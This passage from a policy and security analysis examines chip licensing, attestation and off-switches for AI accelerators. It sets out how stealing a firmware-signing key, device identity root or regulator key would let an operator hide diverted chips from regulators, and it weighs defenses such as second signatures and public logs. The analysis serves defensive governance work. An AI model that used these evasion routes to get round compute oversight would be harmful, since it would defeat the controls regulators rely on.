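1. After secure boot, the chip looks for a license that names its own device ID, has a higher number than any license it has already used, and carries the regulator's valid signature.
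2. If it finds one, it records the license number and adds the allowance to a meter.
3. It counts the meter down as it runs. At zero, it looks for another license.
4. If there is none, it refuses to compute.

Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second, roughly the speed of an H100, would use those up in just under seven days. The chip also needs tamper-resistant memory for the license numbers. Petrie suggests using spare fuses but guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If each license used one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years at this rate, so real licenses would probably have to last longer.

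Licensing depends on the regulator's key, which signs the licenses, and on the manufacturer's key, which signs the firmware that checks them. It also needs a device ID that the owner can't change, because otherwise one license would work on thousands of chips.

An off-switch can work the same way, with the chip stopping when its license runs out. If the chip instead stops when it receives a signed order, anyone with the order-signing key can stop it immediately.

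To report computing use, a chip would count its own operations and sign the total with its attestation key. The signature depends on the device identity root, while the total depends on the firmware that does the counting, and therefore on the firmware-signing key and the reference values that identify approved firmware.

### With the firmware-signing key

Suppose a company tells a regulator it keeps 10,000 accelerators in an approved data center, but has moved 2,000 of them to another country. The chips need licenses, and the regulator expects regular location and usage reports. The company's ability to hide the move depends on which key it has stolen.

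With the manufacturer's firmware-signing key, the company can install altered firmware that skips the license check and reports whatever usage the company chooses. The chip's secure boot accepts this firmware because its signature is valid. Attestation of the server's main processor doesn't detect the change either, because it doesn't cover the GPU's firmware. Power meters and network switches elsewhere in the cluster might record more activity than the GPUs report, but the company runs those too and can edit any reading that nobody else has signed.

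The overseer is in a better position, because any altered H100 that has to report to a verifier would fail attestation. (A chip with version-based keys like AMD's could pass.)

The company would therefore do better to alter only the 2,000 chips it moved, which licensing was supposed to stop, and leave the 8,000 in the approved data center alone. No verifier contacts the secret site, so nobody sees the altered measurements.

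A location check would still reveal the missing chips, because their answers would arrive late or not at all, unless the altered firmware could read out their identity keys and copy them to a machine at the approved site. Nvidia has not published enough information to rule that out. A regulator who uses location checks would probably notice the theft's effects, but would not if relying only on licenses.

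### With the device identity root

With a stolen root key, the company can generate 2,000 new key pairs on a few ordinary computers in the approved data center and issue certificates with the missing chips' serial numbers. Those computers then pass attestation, answer every location check on time and report whatever usage the regulator expects.

The real chips are unchanged. They still reject altered firmware, and the 2,000 abroad still need licenses, but the company can apply for them. The regulator believes that the chips are where they should be, so it issues licenses for their device IDs, and the company sends these licenses to the secret site. A license is a file that works wherever the chip is. Stealing the identity root therefore defeats licensing too, even though the thief never obtains the license key.

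Customers are also at risk at the server level. An invented GPU can't do any computing, but a machine posing as a protected GPU could pass a customer's work to a real GPU whose protection is turned off. The customer would get correct results, but the operator could read the data.

Forged signatures cannot hide the fraud's physical effects in the cluster. Two thousand H100s draw up to 1.4 megawatts at full load and fill 250 eight-GPU servers. An inspector with an independent power meter could notice that the approved site uses too little electricity for the work it reports. The company could say that the chips were idle, but its forged usage reports would also have to show them idle.

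An overseer who has only signed data cannot detect the failure, because every signature is valid. The best remaining evidence is the manufacturer's production record, which would contain none of the 2,000 false public keys, provided the record exists and the thief has not changed it. A visit could also expose the false keys, but Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act's "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. A company that knew the date could borrow chips or fill the racks with convincing dummies.

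### With the regulator's license key

Of the three keys, the license key is the least useful for hiding a diversion. The company can use it to write licenses for its missing chips, but not to make the chips appear to be in the approved data center. The key becomes valuable once the regulator has discovered the diversion and stopped issuing licenses, or if the regulator never checks locations.

This theft is also the hardest to spot by examining the hardware. The chip runs genuine firmware with the right measurements, the server and cluster operate normally, and the overseer receives a valid attestation report. Only comparing the licenses that chips have used with those the regulator has issued would reveal the forgeries. Petrie suggests that chips attest to their license use so that owners can't stockpile licenses. Those reports would also expose forged licenses, but chips at a secret site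 would not send the reports.

A thief could also use this key to disable other people's chips. In Petrie's design, every new license must have a higher number than the last. A chip that accepted a forged license with the highest possible number and a tiny allowance could not accept any genuine license afterward. If the chip recorded the number in fuses, the damage could be permanent. The thief would need a way to load the forged license, for instance by breaking into the server. Limiting how far the number can jump would reduce the danger. The victims would notice immediately, unlike those of the other forgeries, though they might not know the cause.

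The key's exposure to theft depends on the type of license. A regulator that issues licenses lasting weeks or months can keep the key on a computer with no network connection. Petrie proposes that chips without suitable memory request fresh permission whenever they start. The regulator would then need a system that signs answers immediately, which a thief could reach more easily.

The regulator's public key is in the firmware, so replacing a stolen license key requires the manufacturer to release firmware with a new public key and raise the minimum version. A company that has hidden its chips would not install the new firmware, so forged licenses would keep working on those chips.

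### Two of three regulators

Petrie recognizes that a single license key is a risk and suggests requiring each license to be signed by several regulators, or by a fraction of them such as two-thirds, so that one regulator's stolen key would not be enough to issue a license. Petrie also warns that the manufacturer's firmware-signing key must stay secret, since anyone who has it can make modified firmware look legitimate. The multi-regulator scheme is therefore still vulnerable to the theft of the manufacturer's key.

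Suppose three regulators have public keys A, B and C, and a chip's firmware contains all three, along with the rule that a license needs two valid signatures. The manufacturer signs the firmware, and only that signature protects the list of keys from changes. A thief with the manufacturer's signing key can replace A, B and C with three public keys of their own, sign the altered firmware and install it. The chip checks the manufacturer's signature, finds it valid and starts. From then on, it accepts any license signed with two of the thief's keys and rejects every license from the real regulators.

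The number of regulators makes no difference. A rule that required 99 signatures out of 100 would fail in the same way, since the thief could replace 100 keys instead of three or, more simply, delete the rule.

Suppose, for illustration, that each key has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others. With one regulator, licensing fails if a thief gets either that regulator's key or the manufacturer's, and the chance of that is about 2 percent. Requiring signatures from two of three regulators lowers the chance to about 1.03 percent. Adding more regulators can't bring it below 1 percent, because the manufacturer's key alone is still enough.

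The scheme also gives the manufacturer more power than Petrie seems to want. Petrie argues that chip makers probably should not decide who gets licenses, because they have a conflict of interest. But a manufacturer that disagreed with the regulators could replace their keys without stealing anything. So could a government able to compel the manufacturer or, as Petrie notes, an employee who slipped a backdoor into a release.

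Moving the regulators' public keys into fuses would not be enough, because altered firmware could ignore them and let the chip run. Fixed hardware would have to either check the licenses and be able to stop the chip, or reject any firmware that the regulators had not also signed. Petrie presents the firmware design as a first step that might take a year to deploy, ahead of a more secure hardware version two to four years away. The firmware design has the advantage of speed because the update could reach chips already sold. Petrie infers from Nvidia's product brief that the H100 has the necessary firmware checks and protection against old versions. Until the hardware version arrives, the scheme is only as secure as the manufacturer's signing process.

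### Six ways to limit a theft

| Defense | Firmware-signing key | Device identity root | Regulator's license key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware module | Stops copying, but not misuse | Same | Same |
| Threshold signing | Stops a thief who has too few shares | Same | Same |
| Second signature on firmware | Stops forged firmware | No effect | No effect |
| Public log of signed firmware | Exposes forgeries to anyone who checks | No effect | No effect |
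| Independent roots from different vendors | Little effect | Stops a thief who has only one root | No effect |
| Separate verification hardware | Can expose false usage reports | Can expose missing chips | Can expose unlicensed use at monitored sites |

A secure hardware module generates a signing key and uses it to sign files without releasing it. Since June 2023, industry rules have required software publishers to keep new code-signing keys in such hardware. Had Nvidia kept its driver-signing keys in a module, Lapsus$ could not have copied and published them. But a module signs whatever an authorized system sends it, including malicious code. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' network-management software during the build process, and the company then signed and distributed it.

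Threshold signing divides a key into shares, so that perhaps three of five machines must cooperate to produce a signature and no machine ever has the whole key. Companies that store cryptocurrency for customers use it widely. With suitable methods, the result is an ordinary signature that existing chips can check without modification, so a vendor could divide a key those chips already trust, provided it destroyed every copy of the original. No accelerator vendor appears to have said publicly that it signs firmware this way. The benefit is small if all five machines are on the same network, or if their operators approve whatever the build system produces. Ideally, each operator would compile the firmware separately and compare the hashes before signing.

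A second signature gives another organization, such as a regulator, a veto over firmware. The chip holds the manufacturer's and the second signer's public keys in fixed hardware, and starts only firmware that both have signed. This closes the gap in Petrie's design, because a thief who changed the list of regulators would also need the second signer's approval. Caliptra, the open security core for data-center chips, already lets a machine's owner add a signature alongside the vendor's. Under export controls, the owner is the one who might break the rules, so someone else would have to sign. The second signer could also delay an urgent security fix, and foreign buyers might not want chips whose firmware needs the US government's approval.

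Apple publishes measurements of the software on its Private Cloud Compute servers, which handle some AI requests from its phones and computers, in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite. The devices send data only to servers whose software is listed there. If accelerator firmware had a similar log, a thief would have to either publish the forged firmware in it, where the manufacturer could notice it, or leave it out and have verifiers reject it. This would protect customers, but it wouldn't stop forged firmware from running on a smuggled chip that never contacts a verifier. To prevent that, the chip itself would have to require proof that its firmware was in the log, and the log operator's signature would then serve as the second signature. Separate logs of device certificates and licenses would help against the other two thefts.

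Independent roots would let an overseer require two reports, one from the GPU and one from a security chip certified by another company. Someone who stole Nvidia's root could forge only the GPU's report. However, Nvidia's current security chips accept only Nvidia's certificates. Many servers already combine a GPU report with one from an Intel or AMD processor, but researchers have used cheap equipment to extract the keys for such processor reports. The processor's root therefore adds little protection when the server's owner is the adversary.

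An inspector could supply and seal verification hardware that is separate from the AI chip, such as a power meter or network monitor. This hardware has its own key, so a thief with the chip maker's keys can't forge its readings. International nuclear inspectors similarly use their own cameras and seals, but no AI data center is publicly known to have such a system. The equipment can show that the approved site is doing less work than it reports, as long as inspectors check the seals often enough, but it can't find the 2,000 chips at the secret site.

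If licensing has to work on unmonitored chips, the second signature is the most useful of these safeguards, because only it would still stop a thief who had the manufacturer's key. For location checks, the production record and a log of device certificates matter more.

### Who could switch the chips off

In August 2025, Nvidia argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* against hardware that could disable a GPU remotely without its user's knowledge and consent. The company said that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches, because a kill switch would be a permanent flaw beyond the user's control and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." It argued that sound security uses several layers so that no single weakness can shut down a system, and that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. It added that its GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management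 systems, where an unexpected shutdown could be dangerous.

Nvidia's historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993. The government arranged to keep a copy of each chip's key so that it could read messages when it had legal authority. Nvidia says the flaws researchers found could have let malicious parties tamper with the system. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, instead let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The example is therefore better evidence that users can evade such controls than that outsiders can take them over.

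A good reply to Nvidia's main argument is that the single point of failure already exists. Nvidia can sign firmware that makes a GPU stop working, and so can anyone who steals its firmware-signing key. Nvidia has also chosen to restrict how customers use its products, by limiting cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards. Petrie thinks a license check would probably be simpler to build than the mining limit, because it would not have to distinguish between kinds of work. If a single key that can disable many GPUs is unacceptable, Nvidia's current arrangement needs as much scrutiny as a regulator's would.

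But using these keys for governance would make them more attractive to thieves. At an assumed $30,000 each, the 2,000 chips in the example are worth $60 million, and a stolen firmware key could remove the controls from any number of others. Smugglers and foreign governments would have reason to spend heavily on a theft that today would mostly interest spies and extortionists.

Governance controls could also make a key theft more harmful. Today, a thief who wants to disable GPUs has to get malicious firmware onto each one, which normally means breaking into each owner's servers. An off-switch that responds to signed orders would need a permanent channel for delivering them, and a thief could use that channel too. If chips required expiring licenses, an attacker could disable them without sending them anything, by keeping the regulator from issuing new licenses until owners ran out. Every chip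 that depended on the licenses would then stop, including those in hospitals.

This is a strong objection to remote off-switches, a serious one to licenses, and a much weaker one to location checks. A thief who forges a location report misleads an auditor but does not stop a chip from working, although a falsely accused company could lose its supply of new chips. Nvidia's position now partly reflects this difference. In 2025 the company contrasted kill switches with optional software under the customer's control, yet Fleet Intelligence will not be optional for foreign neoclouds. Stanciuc cites Bloomberg's description of the new program as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

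Regulators could make licensing less dangerous by exempting chips in medical and safety equipment and by letting owners keep a reserve of licenses. Four spare weekly licenses could get an owner through a four-week outage, but they could also let a smuggler who took the chips and licenses run the chips for four more weeks after the regulator cut off the supply.
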